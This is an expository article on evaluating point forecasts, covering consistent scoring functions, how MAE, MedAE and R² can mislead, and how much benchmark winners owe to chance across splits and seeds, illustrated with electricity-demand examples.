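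Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean, but it has plenty of company. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, under some smoothness conditions, the scoring functions consistent for the mean are exactly the Bregman functions. Each is built from a convex curve $\phi$, one that bends upwards or is straight:

$$S(x,y) = \phi(y) - \big[\phi(x) + (y-x)\,\phi'(x)\big].$$

The bracket is the height, at the outcome, of the tangent drawn at the forecast, so the penalty is how far the curve lies above that tangent. With $\phi(x) = x^2$, this is the squared error. The mean $\mu$ is always the best forecast because the expected penalty for reporting $x$ minus that for reporting $\mu$ is $\phi(\mu) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(\mu - x)$, which can't be negative, since a convex curve never falls below its tangent. Choosing $\phi(x) = -\log x$ gives QLIKE, which *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*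 (2026) describes as a regular choice for variance forecasts in finance. Up to a constant factor, squared error is the only Bregman function that depends on the error alone.

The median is a special case of a quantile. The $\alpha$-quantile is the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability $\alpha$, and the scoring functions consistent for it have the form

$$S(x,y) = \big(\mathbb{1}(x \ge y) - \alpha\big)\big(g(x) - g(y)\big),$$

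where $g$ never decreases and $\mathbb{1}(x \ge y)$ is 1 if the forecast is at least as high as the outcome and 0 otherwise. Gneiting calls these functions generalised piecewise linear. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $g(x) = 2x$ the formula is the absolute error. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $g(x) = x$, each MWh of under-forecasting costs 0.8 and each MWh of over-forecasting costs 0.2. If running short really is four times as expensive as buying too much, the power company wants the 80% quantile, which is 520 MWh, and neither MAE nor MSE will get it out of a forecaster.

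*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists means, quantiles and ratios of expectations among the elicitable features. The variance is not elicitable, for a reason that goes back to Kent Osband's work in 1985. If demand is certain to be 0, its variance is 0, and the same is true if demand is certain to be 10. Under a strictly consistent scoring function, a report of 0 would therefore have the lowest expected penalty in both cases. It would then also have the lowest expected penalty under a fifty-fifty mixture of the two distributions, since that penalty is the average of the other two, even though the variance of the mixture is 25.

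Choosing a consistent function doesn't always settle the ranking. According to Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, strict consistency alone justifies a comparison only when one of the forecasters reports the true value. If two imperfect forecasts are on the same side of the truth, the nearer one has the lower expected penalty under mild conditions. If they are on opposite sides, the ranking can depend on the function. Suppose the true mean is 10 and the forecasts are 5 and 16. Expected squared error ranks 5 first, since it exceeds its minimum by 25 for that forecast and by 36 for the other. QLIKE ranks 16 first, with excesses of about 0.31 for 5 and 0.10 for 16, although both functions are strictly consistent for the mean. Fissler and Ziegel conclude that the evaluator should choose the function before looking at the data, to prevent manipulation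 of the ranking, and should tell the forecasters which function it is.

### The statistician and the pessimist

Gneiting ran a simulation to show what happens when the score isn't matched to the forecast. He generated a volatile asset value $Y_t = Z_t^2$, where $Z_t$ is a normal random number with mean zero and variance $\sigma_t^2 = 0.75\sigma_{t-1}^2 + 0.2Y_{t-1} + 0.05$. Given the information available the day before, the mean of $Y_t$ is $\sigma_t^2$. A "statistician" knows this variance and forecasts it, while an "optimist" always forecasts 5 and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Gneiting scored 100,000 forecasts from each, then added "Mr. Bayes", who knows what the statistician knows but reports whichever number is best for the score in use.

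| Forecaster | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | **5.07** | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |
| Mr. Bayes | **5.07** | **0.86** |

On MAE the pessimist narrowly beats the statistician, even though he has never looked at the data and she knows the true variance. The main cause is skew rather than chance. The square of a normal random number falls below its mean about 68% of the time, so the statistician, who forecasts the mean, is usually too high. The median is only 0.455 times the variance. On a day when the variance is 1, its long-run average, the expected absolute error is 0.857 for the median, 0.962 for the pessimist's forecast of 0.05, which is too low, and 0.968 for the statistician's forecast of 1, which is too high. When Mr. Bayes forecasts 0.455 times the variance, his MAE drops to 0.86, which is lower than the pessimist's.

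Percentage errors distort the comparison further. The pessimist's mean absolute percentage error is about 14,000 and the statistician's is about 258,000, because dividing by an outcome near zero gives an enormous number. Mr. Bayes forecasts 0.0000000001 every day and scores 1.00, because a forecast that close to zero is almost never off by more than 100%. If the evaluator divides the error by the forecast instead of the outcome, the optimist scores better than both the statistician and the pessimist.

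*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) supports this with an experiment comparing invented forecasters who predict the time until an event. Scoring their median forecasts by absolute error, which is strictly consistent for the median, restored the expected ranking.

### What minimises MedAE

Over many cases with the same distribution, a forecast's MedAE is half the length of the shortest interval that is centred on the forecast and contains half of the outcomes. The forecast that minimises MedAE is therefore the midpoint of the shortest interval anywhere that holds half of the probability. Elamir (2026), in *Exploring Multivariate Data Using Median Absolute Deviation Depth*, calls this point the median radius centre and stresses that it need not be the median, which has equal probability on either side, because it depends on where the probability is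 most concentrated. A forecaster can estimate it from past data by sorting the observations, finding the shortest window that covers half of them, and taking the midpoint of that window.

As Elamir says, the idea isn't new. Peter Rousseeuw's least median of squares, a method from the 1980s for fitting lines to data with many outliers, minimises the median squared error. Squaring doesn't change which absolute error is in the middle, so with an odd number of cases the method is the same as minimising MedAE on the training data.

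If a distribution is symmetric with a single peak, its mean, median and shortest-half midpoint coincide, so the choice of measure doesn't affect the best forecast. In a skewed distribution, they differ. Suppose the length of power cuts in the town follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 hour, so the chance of a cut lasting longer than $t$ hours is $e^{-t}$. The median is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 hours. The density falls steadily from zero, so the shortest interval holding half of the probability runs from 0 to 0.693 hours, and its midpoint is 0.347 hours.

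For a forecast of $c$ hours, the expected squared error is $1 + (1-c)^2$ and the expected absolute error is $c - 1 + 2e^{-c}$. For any $c$ of at least 0.347, the MedAE is the distance $r$ that solves

$$e^{-(c-r)} - e^{-(c+r)} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

For a lower forecast, the median absolute error is $0.693 - c$, which grows as the forecast falls because the interval around the forecast then extends below zero, where the distribution has no probability. Three forecasters who all know the distribution would score as follows.

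| Forecast (hours) | MSE | MAE | MedAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean) | **1** | 0.736 | 0.636 |
| 0.693 (median) | 1.094 | **0.693** | 0.481 |
| 0.347 (midpoint) | 1.427 | 0.761 | **0.347** |

Each forecaster comes first on one measure, although they all have the same information. An analyst who saw only the MedAE column might conclude that the third forecaster was nearly twice as accurate as the first.

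### MedAE is not an average of penalties

MAE and MSE are averages, so each case contributes its own penalty and the best forecast for one case doesn't depend on the others. With MedAE, it can. Suppose half of the town's power cuts are ordinary faults, with a mean length of 1 hour, and half come from storm damage, with a mean of 10 hours. Both kinds have exponentially distributed lengths, and the forecaster always knows which kind each cut is. If she forecasts the value that minimises MedAE for each kind separately, 0.347 and 3.47 hours, her MedAE over all the cuts is about 1.3 hours. If she forecasts 0.9 hours for every cut, her MedAE falls to 0.9 hours, the lowest possible value. About 83% of the ordinary cuts and 17% of the storm cuts are then within 0.9 hours of the forecast, which makes half of the total. A model that couldn't distinguish storm damage from ordinary faults could therefore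 get the best possible MedAE on this test.

A different per-case penalty couldn't do the same job either, even when all the cases have the same distribution. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) prove in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that the shortest interval with a given probability isn't elicitable for broad classes of distributions. One of their examples, taken from earlier work by Frongillo and Kash, rules out the midpoint as well. If half of the probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other half evenly between 2 and 5, the shortest interval holding half runs from 0 to 1, and its midpoint is 0.5. Moving a tiny amount of probability from the first range into the gap between 1 and 2 extends the shortest interval to 2 and shifts its midpoint to 1. But if 0.5 had a lower expected penalty than 1 before the move, it would still have one afterwards, because moving so little probability changes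 an average only slightly.

This makes MedAE a strange target for forecasters. Probably few people who report it intend to reward forecasting the midpoint of the shortest interval containing half the probability.

### Demand that is mostly zero

A warehouse sells five units of a spare part on one day in five, and nobody can predict which days. Mean demand is 1 unit a day and median demand is 0.

| Daily forecast | MSE | MAE | MedAE |
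|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **1** | **0** |
| 1 | **4** | 1.6 | 1 |

When a part has no demand on most days, a pattern forecasters call intermittent demand, always forecasting zero wins easily on MAE and gets a perfect MedAE. But a warehouse that stocked the part accordingly would never have one to sell. If the chance of zero demand is above 50% every day, even a model that used the true distribution would have to forecast zero to minimize its expected MAE, so it would score the same as one that always forecasts zero.

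In the M5 competition, teams forecast daily unit sales at Walmart, and many of the series contained lots of zeros. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) explain in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that absolute errors would have given better scores to methods with forecasts close to zero, whereas the aim was to forecast average sales. The organisers therefore chose a scaled version of RMSE. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) had already argued that experience from earlier competitions was no guide to intermittent demand, because those competitions hadn't dealt specifically with it, and proposed new measures built around the mean.

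Squared error rewards forecasting the mean, but the mean may not be what the warehouse needs either. To meet demand in full on at least 90% of days, it has to keep five units in stock, and the measure to use is the piecewise linear one with $\alpha = 0.9$.

### Naming the target first

In *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for Swiss actuaries, Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023) recommend first deciding which feature of the distribution the business needs and checking that it is elicitable, and only then choosing a scoring function that is strictly consistent for it and comparing the models on test data. Their example uses about 82,000 insurance claims for injured workers, with costs so skewed that the mean is far above the median. They choose the mean, partly because the expected cost of a portfolio is the sum of the expected costs of its claims, a property medians lack.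 The same property matters when planning the work of repair crews. If a hundred ordinary power cuts will take about 100 hours to fix, a manager who added up the median forecasts would plan for 69 hours, and one who added up the forecasts with the best MedAE would plan for 35.

If the loss from each error is known, Fissler and Ziegel would use it as the scoring function without first choosing a target. The right forecast is then the one that minimises that loss.

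The training loss should also match the target. An ordinary linear regression minimises squared error on the training data, so its forecasts estimate the mean. If an analyst uses MAE to compare it with a model trained on absolute error, the second model has an advantage on skewed data that is unrelated to how well it uses the inputs. The mismatch is easy to miss when an analyst fits a model to the logarithms of the data by least squares and then converts the forecasts back. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) notes that errors on the logarithmic scale lead to the geometric mean. For the ordinary power cuts, the geometric mean is 0.56 hours, well below the true mean of 1 hour, so such a model will do poorly on MSE however good its inputs are.

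### Reporting several measures

Many users still want several measures. A company may not know exactly what its errors cost, or different departments may use the same forecast for different things. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* describes scoring the same forecasts in several ways as a kind of sanity check. It also cites a 2021 study by Koutsandreas and others, who found that with large samples a wide variety of measures agreed on the best methods, and that optimising one measure and testing on another made no significant difference to final accuracy. But *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, follows the forecaster Stephan Kolassa in holding that scoring one point forecast with several measures usually makes no sense, since a different number minimises each.

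The finding by Koutsandreas and others is reassuring for roughly symmetric data, where the mean and median nearly coincide, so rankings should differ little between measures. It can't be a general rule, even with a large sample, because the pessimist had a lower MAE than the statistician in Gneiting's simulation of 100,000 forecasts.

Gneiting accepts the use of several measures, provided they are all consistent for the same target or, failing that, forecasters can submit a different forecast for each. This condition makes disagreements between the measures informative. When the statistician has to submit one number, she wins on MSE and loses on MAE only because she chose to report the mean. Once she can submit the median for MAE, she wins on both. If two models still rank differently on the two measures after each forecast has been adapted to the measure, the models differ in what they predict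 well. For example, one might predict ordinary days well but underestimate the chance of a heatwave, which would leave its medians accurate and its means too low.

If a model produces a whole predictive distribution, the analyst can read the mean, the median or any quantile from it, so adapting the forecast to a measure takes little computing. Other models need a separate fit for each measure, which takes more computing but is otherwise routine.

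A weather service can publish only one maximum temperature for a given afternoon, and the public will judge that forecast in many ways. According to Taggart, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology used to ask its forecasters for a single temperature without telling them which feature of the distribution to report or how it would score them. It later adopted the Huber loss, for which the best forecast is the Huber mean. In the power-cut example, the Huber mean lies between the median and the mean. With a threshold of 0.6 hours, it is 0.75 hours for ordinary power cuts, compared with a median of 0.69 hours and a mean of 1 hour.

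## R² on held-out data

On held-out data, R² can be negative and can differ from the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes. Textbooks introduce it as the share of the variance in the outcomes that a model explains, a number between 0 and 1, which is correct for a linear regression scored on its own training data.

To see why, split each outcome's distance from the mean into the forecast's distance from the mean and the error, then square and add up:

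$$\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2 = \sum_i (\hat y_i-\bar y)^2 + \sum_i e_i^2 + 2\sum_i e_i(\hat y_i-\bar y).$$

On the training data, least squares makes the last sum zero if the regression includes a constant term. If the sum weren't zero, stretching or shrinking the forecasts around the mean would reduce the squared error, so the fit wouldn't be the best one. The total then divides into an explained and an unexplained part. Neither can be negative, so R² is a true share of the total. On new data, the last sum need not be zero.

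### Perfect correlation with a negative R²

Suppose the outcomes are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, with a variance of 200, and a model forecasts 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The correlation is 1, but every forecast is 20 too high, so MSE is 400 and R² is 1 − 400/200 = −1. If the model forecasts double each outcome, the correlation is still 1, but MSE is 1,100 and R² is −4.5. The scikit-learn documentation for *sklearn.metrics.r2_score* includes an example with outcomes of 1, 2 and 3 and forecasts of 3, 2 and 1. The squared correlation is again 1, but R² is −3.

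A little algebra shows where the difference comes from. Let $r$ be the correlation, $k$ the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the outcomes, and $b$ the average error divided by the standard deviation of the outcomes. Then

$$R^2 = r^2 - (k-r)^2 - b^2.$$

R² therefore never exceeds the squared correlation, and equals it only if the forecasts have the same mean as the outcomes and a standard deviation $r$ times as large. Forecasts that are only weakly related to the outcomes should therefore stay close to the mean. Naveh, Miller and Keinan (2026) chose R² over correlation in *Cell-Type-Specific Expression Is Hard to Predict from Bulk* because it penalises errors of bias and scale.

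*Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) uses data from 620 people whose sociability researchers had tried to predict from their smartphone use. A linear regression on 100 measures of phone use gave held-out forecasts with a correlation of 0.24 and an R² of −0.171. The forecasts put people in a somewhat sensible order, but if the average error was near zero, the formula above implies that they varied about 0.72 times as much as the outcomes, three times as much as they should have. With 600 measures, nearly as many as there were people, R² was −155.

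So the correlation measures how good the forecasts could be if someone rescaled them correctly. A company that uses the forecasts as they are needs R² or MSE.

### What the model has to beat

The reference forecast in the usual R² is the mean of the test outcomes, which nobody knows when the forecasts are due. The mean of the training outcomes is available in time. Its MSE on the test data is

$$\text{Var}(y_{\text{test}}) + (\bar y_{\text{test}} - \bar y_{\text{train}})^2,$$

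so it is never a harder reference to beat than the test mean. Suppose demand averaged 480 MWh in the training period and 520 in the test period, with a test variance of 400, and a model has an MSE of 500. Its R² is −0.25 against the test mean and 0.75 against the training mean, whose MSE is 2,000. The negative value doesn't show that the model is useless, because the forecast that beat it was not on offer.

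*The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines the measure by comparing a model's forecasts with the training mean. It likens this to a measure that Campbell and Thompson used in 2008 to test whether anything could predict stock returns better than their historical average. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) instead uses zero as the reference forecast, so the denominator is the mean of the squared returns.

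For a series with a trend, any fixed number is a weak reference. Suppose a fast-growing town's demand rises by 1 MWh a day, plus independent daily noise with a standard deviation of 5 MWh. The company trains on 100 days and tests on the next 100. One forecaster knows the trend exactly, so her only errors are the noise and her MSE is 25. Another repeats yesterday's demand. His error is one day's growth plus the difference between two days' noise, which gives an MSE of 1 + 25 + 25 = 51. Their expected scores are as follows.

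| Reference forecast | MSE of the reference | R², trend known | R², yesterday repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training mean | 10,858 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Test mean | 858 | 0.971 | 0.941 |
| Yesterday's demand | 51 | 0.51 | 0 |

Repeating yesterday's figure gives an R² of 0.94 by the usual formula. Most of the test variance, about 833 of the 858, comes from the trend moving demand away from its average, so any forecast that roughly follows the level will have a high R². A model with an MSE of 60 would have an R² of 0.93, but the company would get better forecasts by repeating yesterday's meter reading.

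The same thing happens without a trend. In a random walk, each value is the last one plus an unpredictable step. KDnuggets' *How (not) to use Machine Learning for time series forecasting* (2019) describes a model that had in effect learned to repeat the previous value of such a series, and its R² was high although the steps were impossible to predict. Over $n$ values, the variance of a random walk around its own mean averages about $n/6$ times the variance of one step, so the R² from repeating the last value rises with the length of the test, typically from around 0.9 over 60 values to 0.99 over 600.

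One safeguard is to score the predicted change instead of the predicted level. The errors are identical, because yesterday's value cancels out, but the denominator is now the variance of the daily changes. In the growing town this variance is about 50, and R² drops to 0.5 for the forecaster who knows the trend and to −0.02 for the one who repeats yesterday's value. A model of monthly electricity demand can have a high R² merely because it predicts the usual difference between winter and summer. For seasonal series, the natural reference is therefore the same day last week or the same month last year.

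These choices affect how impressive the best model's R² looks, but not how models rank on a given test set, because every model there has the same denominator.

### Comparing and averaging R² across test sets

R² depends on both the model's errors and the spread of the test outcomes, so it can differ between periods or datasets even when the errors are the same size.

Averages of R² have the same problem. In cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into parts called folds and tests the model on each in turn. Suppose there are two folds of equal size, one from winter with a variance of 100 and one from spring with a variance of 4.

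| | Winter MSE | Spring MSE | Mean MSE | Winter R² | Spring R² | Mean R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 2 | **6** | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 14 | 1 | 7.5 | 0.86 | 0.75 | **0.805** |

Model A has the lower mean MSE, but model B has the higher mean R², even though the two measures agree on which model is better within each fold. The averages disagree because R² divides each fold's MSE by that fold's variance. One unit of MSE in spring therefore counts 25 times as much as one in winter, so B's advantage of 1 in spring outweighs A's advantage of 4 in winter when R² is averaged.

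The alternative is to pool the folds by adding up all their squared errors and dividing once by the total sum of squares around the overall mean. If both folds have the same mean, the pooled R² is 1 − 6/52 = 0.885 for A and 1 − 7.5/52 = 0.856 for B. If the means differ, the denominator is larger but still the same for both models, so pooled R² always gives the same ranking as overall MSE. Someone who cares about relative accuracy in each season might still prefer the mean R², but that should be a deliberate choice, and people who average the R² column of a spreadsheet usually haven't considered the alternative.

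Small folds make the problems with averaging R² worse. If a fold has two test cases with nearly equal outcomes, their variance is near zero, and an ordinary error gives an enormous negative R². No other single fold can offset it, since R² can't exceed 1. With one case per fold, R² isn't defined. If all the outcomes in a fold are equal, scikit-learn by default gives imperfect forecasts a score of 0, whether they are off by a hundred-millionth, as in the documentation's example, or by a thousand, and that 0 goes into the average.

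### A standard error for R²

Hawinkel and colleagues worked out how to estimate R² from a single dataset and how uncertain the estimate is. Their target is an average over all training sets of size $n$, so it describes the method rather than one fitted model. The reference forecast is the training mean $\bar Y$, which is itself an estimate. Its expected squared error on a new case is therefore

$$\text{Var}(Y) + \text{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{n+1}{n}\,\text{Var}(Y).$$

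With the usual unbiased estimate of the variance, the estimator is

$$\hat R^2 = 1 - \frac{\widehat{\text{MSE}}}{\widehat{\text{MST}}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{MST}} = \frac{n+1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2,$$

where the MSE comes from cross-validation, pooled over the folds, or from the bootstrap. Compared with dividing by the plain variance of the $n$ outcomes, this enlarges the denominator by a factor of $(n+1)/(n-1)$. With 20 cases, a model that would have scored exactly 0 gets about 0.095.

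The standard error uses the delta method, which approximates a ratio by a straight line near its estimated value. Writing $v_E$ and $v_T$ for the standard errors of the MSE and MST as fractions of their own sizes, and $\rho$ for the correlation between the two estimates, their formula amounts to

$$\text{SE}(\hat R^2) \approx \frac{\widehat{\text{MSE}}}{\widehat{\text{MST}}}\sqrt{v_E^2 + v_T^2 - 2\rho\, v_E v_T}.$$

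The correlation between the two errors is usually positive, because unusually scattered outcomes raise both, and this makes their ratio vary less than the errors themselves. No formula gives the correlation directly, so the analyst estimates it by recomputing both errors on resampled data or with one case left out at a time. Dividing $\hat R^2$ by its standard error then gives an approximate test of whether the model predicts better than the mean.

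The paper's simulations used a regression with one predictor and 20 to 100 cases, and a penalised regression with 1,000 predictors and 30 to 100 cases. With one predictor, the pooled estimator was unbiased. Averaging R² over folds, with each fold's own variance in the denominator, made the estimates very variable and far too low in small samples, and still somewhat too low with 100 cases. Using the training variance in each fold reduced the scatter but left a downward bias when the signal was weak. The delta-method standard errors tended to be slightly too large, and their 95% intervals had roughly the right coverage when the correlation was estimated by leaving out cases or by resampling them without assuming a model. Intervals taken directly from the bootstrap were sometimes too narrow. With 1,000 predictors and a strong signal, even the pooled estimate was too low in the larger samples,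 because cross-validation fits each model on fewer cases than the full dataset has.

Intervals for R² can be very wide in practice. In one study of 62 rapeseed plants, the activity of 5,000 genes was used to predict leaf width with an R² of 0.72 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.86), the number of seeds with 0.42 (0.03 to 0.82) and the number of leaves with 0.19 (−0.30 to 0.67). The study's test of the seemingly large gap between 0.72 and 0.42 gave a p-value of 0.11.

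This test compares how well the genes predict each trait relative to that trait's own mean. MSEs can't be used for this comparison because leaf width and seed counts have different units. For models of the same outcome, the authors recommend comparing MSEs directly, which avoids approximating the variance of a ratio.

### The R² to expect before collecting outcomes

A low R² on held-out data may mean that the inputs carry little information, or that there were too few cases to extract it. Tipton derives formulas that separate these explanations before anyone has measured an outcome. They apply to leave-one-out cross-validation, which forecasts each case from a model fitted to all the others. For least squares with $n$ cases and $p$ predictors,

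$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] \approx \frac{n\psi - 1}{n-1}, \qquad \psi = \rho^2 - \frac{(1-\rho^2)(p+1)}{(n-p-1)\,D^*}.$$

Here $\rho^2$ (unrelated to the correlation $\rho$ above) is the share of variance that the predictors explain in the population, and the planner has to assume its value. The efficiency factor $D^*$ is 1 if all cases influence the fit equally, and falls towards 0 if a few cases with extreme predictor values dominate it.

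With 100 cases, 10 predictors, $\rho^2 = 0.2$ and $D^* = 1$, the expected held-out R² is 0.09, less than half of $\rho^2$. With 20 predictors that together explain no more than the 10 did, it falls to −0.02. If the 10 predictors are pure noise, it is −0.13, while the training R² averages about 0.10.

Setting the expected R² to zero gives the population share that a model needs to match the mean. For the smartphone regression with 100 measures, many of them highly skewed, $D^*$ was 0.346 and the required share was 36%. The data supported a share between 7% and 20%, so the inputs were informative, but least squares could not be expected to beat the mean with them. Transforming each measure to a roughly normal shape lowered the required share to 17% and raised the actual R² from −0.171 to 0.004. Ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, needed only 2.5% on the untransformed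 measures and reached an R² of 0.079.

Tipton tested the formulas on 1,920 simulated designs, most of them with 1,000 repetitions. When there were at most half as many coefficients as cases, the median error of the least-squares formula was 0.029 with 30 cases and 0.001 with 600. It grew to 0.056 when there were nearly as many coefficients as cases. The ridge formula was too optimistic by about 0.04 when its assumption about the coefficients failed. The formulas assume that cases are unrelated and their outcomes equally noisy, so they don't apply to most time series. They also give only an average, so a study that just meets the break-even requirement will beat the mean in only about half of samples.

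### Is R² more informative than MSE or MAE?

Chicco and colleagues recommend R² as the standard measure for regression in any scientific field, mainly because, in their view, a single R² value can be interpreted on its own. An MSE of 0.7 could come from an excellent model or a terrible one, depending on the units and spread of the data, while they say an R² of 0.8 clearly indicates a very good model whatever the data.

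The point about MSE is correct, but the growing town is a counterexample to the point about R², since repeating yesterday's demand scored 0.94 there. The paper also claims that R² is high only if the model predicts most of the cases correctly, but the river model described earlier had an R² of 0.98 and no skill on 99 days out of 100.

Their experiments compare R² with SMAPE, a percentage error that divides each absolute error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome. They exclude MSE and MAE at the start because those measures have no upper limit. In one example the outcomes are the numbers from 1 to 100, and the forecasts are perfect except for ten zeros. SMAPE is the same whether the zeros replace the smallest ten numbers, ten in the middle or the largest ten, while R² falls from 0.995 to 0.629 to −0.096. This is a good argument against SMAPE, but MSE and MAE also differ across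 the three cases. MSE rises from 3.85 to 309 to 913, and MAE from 0.55 to 5.55 to 9.55.

The authors also predicted a numerical diagnosis code for 615 people, most of them healthy and the rest with hepatitis C, and averaged the scores over 100 random splits.

| Model | R² | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | **0.756** | **0.133** | **0.149** |
| Linear regression | 0.535 | 0.260 | 0.283 |
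| Decision tree | 0.423 | 0.311 | 0.157 |

The decision tree ranks second by MAE, last by R² and MSE, and first by SMAPE and the ordinary percentage error. Chicco and colleagues count it as evidence for R² that three of their six measures, R², MSE and RMSE, produced the same ranking. But these three always agree on a fixed test set, as the paper explains in its methods section, so their agreement adds no support for R². (Averages over 100 splits could disagree, as in the winter and spring example, but here they didn't.) MAE ranks the models differently because it gives large errors less weight, not because R² contains extra information.

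In the *Review History* that PeerJ published, one reviewer called the first version an "anecdotal evaluation" and objected that without a stated standard for judging measures, it is hard to say which is better. Another accepted the findings but thought the paper was one-sided because it hardly discussed the drawbacks of R². The authors then added a second medical dataset, on which all the measures except SMAPE agreed, and this reviewer was satisfied.

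R² uses one more fact about the test data than MSE does, the variance of the outcomes. This helps a reader who sees a single score and doesn't know the field, but it doesn't help in choosing between models on the same test. A table that lists each model's RMSE next to that of a named reference forecast, such as yesterday's demand, gives the reader the same kind of baseline in megawatt-hours.

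## Why the winner on a single split can be chance

Any test of several models produces a winner, even if the models are equally good. Another model might win if the analyst redrew the split, because the test and training cases would both change. The new test set might leave out a storm that had greatly increased one model's average error, and the new training set would lead each method to produce a different model. The random seed, which sets a neural network's starting values and the order of its training data, would usually change too, and tuning might select different hyperparameters.

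New test cases change the measured errors but leave the models alone. New training cases, seeds and hyperparameters produce new models, which may really be better or worse. Eve and colleagues separate the two kinds of variation. If $g$ is the fitted model, $R^*(g)$ its expected error and $R_{\text{test}}(g)$ its test score, then

$$\text{Var}\big[R_{\text{test}}(g)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_g\big[\text{Var}(R_{\text{test}}(g) \mid g)\big]}_{\text{noise in the test score}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_g\big[R^*(g)\big]}_{\text{variation between refitted models}}.$$

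More test cases reduce the noise in the test score but not the variation between refitted models. That variation matters when comparing methods, but not when choosing between models that are already fitted.

Researchers often retrain a network with several seeds on one split and average the scores. This reduces the effect of the seed, but every run is scored on the same test cases, so any error that all the runs share remains. If a method has no randomness, rerunning it on the same split gives the same score.

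### How large each source is

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these sources of variation on five deep-learning tasks, from classifying small images to predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They varied each source 200 times while keeping the others fixed. Redrawing the data caused the most variance. A network's starting values generally caused less than half as much, and the order of the training data caused about as much as the starting values. Repeating the whole hyperparameter search, 20 times with each of three search methods, also added about as much variance on average as the starting values did.

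Bouthillier and colleagues redrew the training and test cases together, so their figure for variation due to the data includes the effects of both. On the three classification tasks, this figure was close to what a simple binomial formula predicts from the size of the test set alone, so most of the variation was probably noise in the test score. The total variation from all sources was about as large as the typical step from one published record to the next. The team then simulated a researcher who runs each method once and declares a winner if the gap is as large as a typical published improvement. This researcher announced an improvement in about 10% of cases where there was none, and missed about 75% of the improvements the team considered meaningful.

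In later measurements, the balance between the sources varied a great deal. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. The best scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst on the test set. But when he split the test images into two halves, the quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. He estimated that the variance in true accuracy was about one-twentieth of the variance in test accuracy. He also found exceptions, including networks with too little training, unstable fine-tuning of a large language model, and test data from a different distribution than the training data, which forecasters often have to deal with.

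With little training data, the refitted models can differ greatly. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) drew 50 training sets of each size from six regression datasets. They scored every model on the same test cases, so the differences came from the training. Their metric was the continuous ranked probability score, which extends absolute error to whole predictive distributions. On data about bicycle hire in Seoul, one type of network had a training size at which a single run's score typically differed from the 50-run average by 94% of that average, and 6% of the runs came within 10% of it. Two other types of network usually became steadily more reliable as the training data grew.

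The scores of fine-tuned language models also vary between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed moved scores about twice as much as the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) crossed three independent draws of training data with eight seeds and found that the seed explained at most 10% of the variance and the draw up to 48%. Using subsamples of a single batch instead of independent draws halved the measured spread on the hardest task, from 0.36 to 0.18. An analyst who only reshuffles one dataset can therefore underestimate how much new data would change the model.

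Published forecasting benchmarks usually vary only the random seed. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) reports the standard deviation of one network's MSE over five seeds. It was never above 0.001 on weather data but reached 0.013, nearly 3% of the MSE, on a dataset about electricity transformers. In *Monotone-Constrained Diffusion Models for Long-Horizon Production Forecasting* (2026), the same models took the top three places on each of three seeds, while another model was fourth on one seed and last on the other two. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) went further and redrew the artificial disturbances it adds to its test series. The rankings of six or seven models barely changed, with average rank correlations between 0.987 and 1. But the underlying series stayed the same, so this doesn't show whether the rankings would hold on other series.

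A method can win on most single splits and still have a worse average score. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the star ratings of reviews. XLM-RoBERTa won on 70–85% of single splits because it was often a little better, but it occasionally failed to learn, which pulled its mean score slightly below BERT's. A larger test set didn't help, since the failures came from training.

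### Comparing models on the same cases

Suppose the power company tests two models that forecast a household's daily electricity use on 400 household-days drawn at random from a year. Both have an MAE near 2.5 kWh, and each model's absolute errors have a standard deviation of 2 kWh, so each MAE has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{400} = 0.10$ kWh. Model A's true MAE is 0.05 kWh, or 2%, lower than Model B's.

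An analyst who looked only at the standard errors might think that the test had almost no chance of detecting this. But much of the noise is common to both models. If the sample happens to include many households that were away on holiday, both models look worse. The analyst should therefore subtract one model's penalty from the other's on each case and work with the loss differences. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' penalties, the standard error of the average difference is

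$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.063 kWh. If the company had tested each model on a separate set of 400 cases, the correlation would be zero and the standard error would be 0.141 kWh.

By the central limit theorem, the average of 400 differences is approximately normal, unless the errors have very heavy tails. Model A therefore has the lower MAE with probability $\Phi(0.05/0.063)$, or 78.5%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With separate test sets, the probability is 64%. A probability of 95% requires about 1,730 shared cases, or about 8,660 cases per model with separate test sets.

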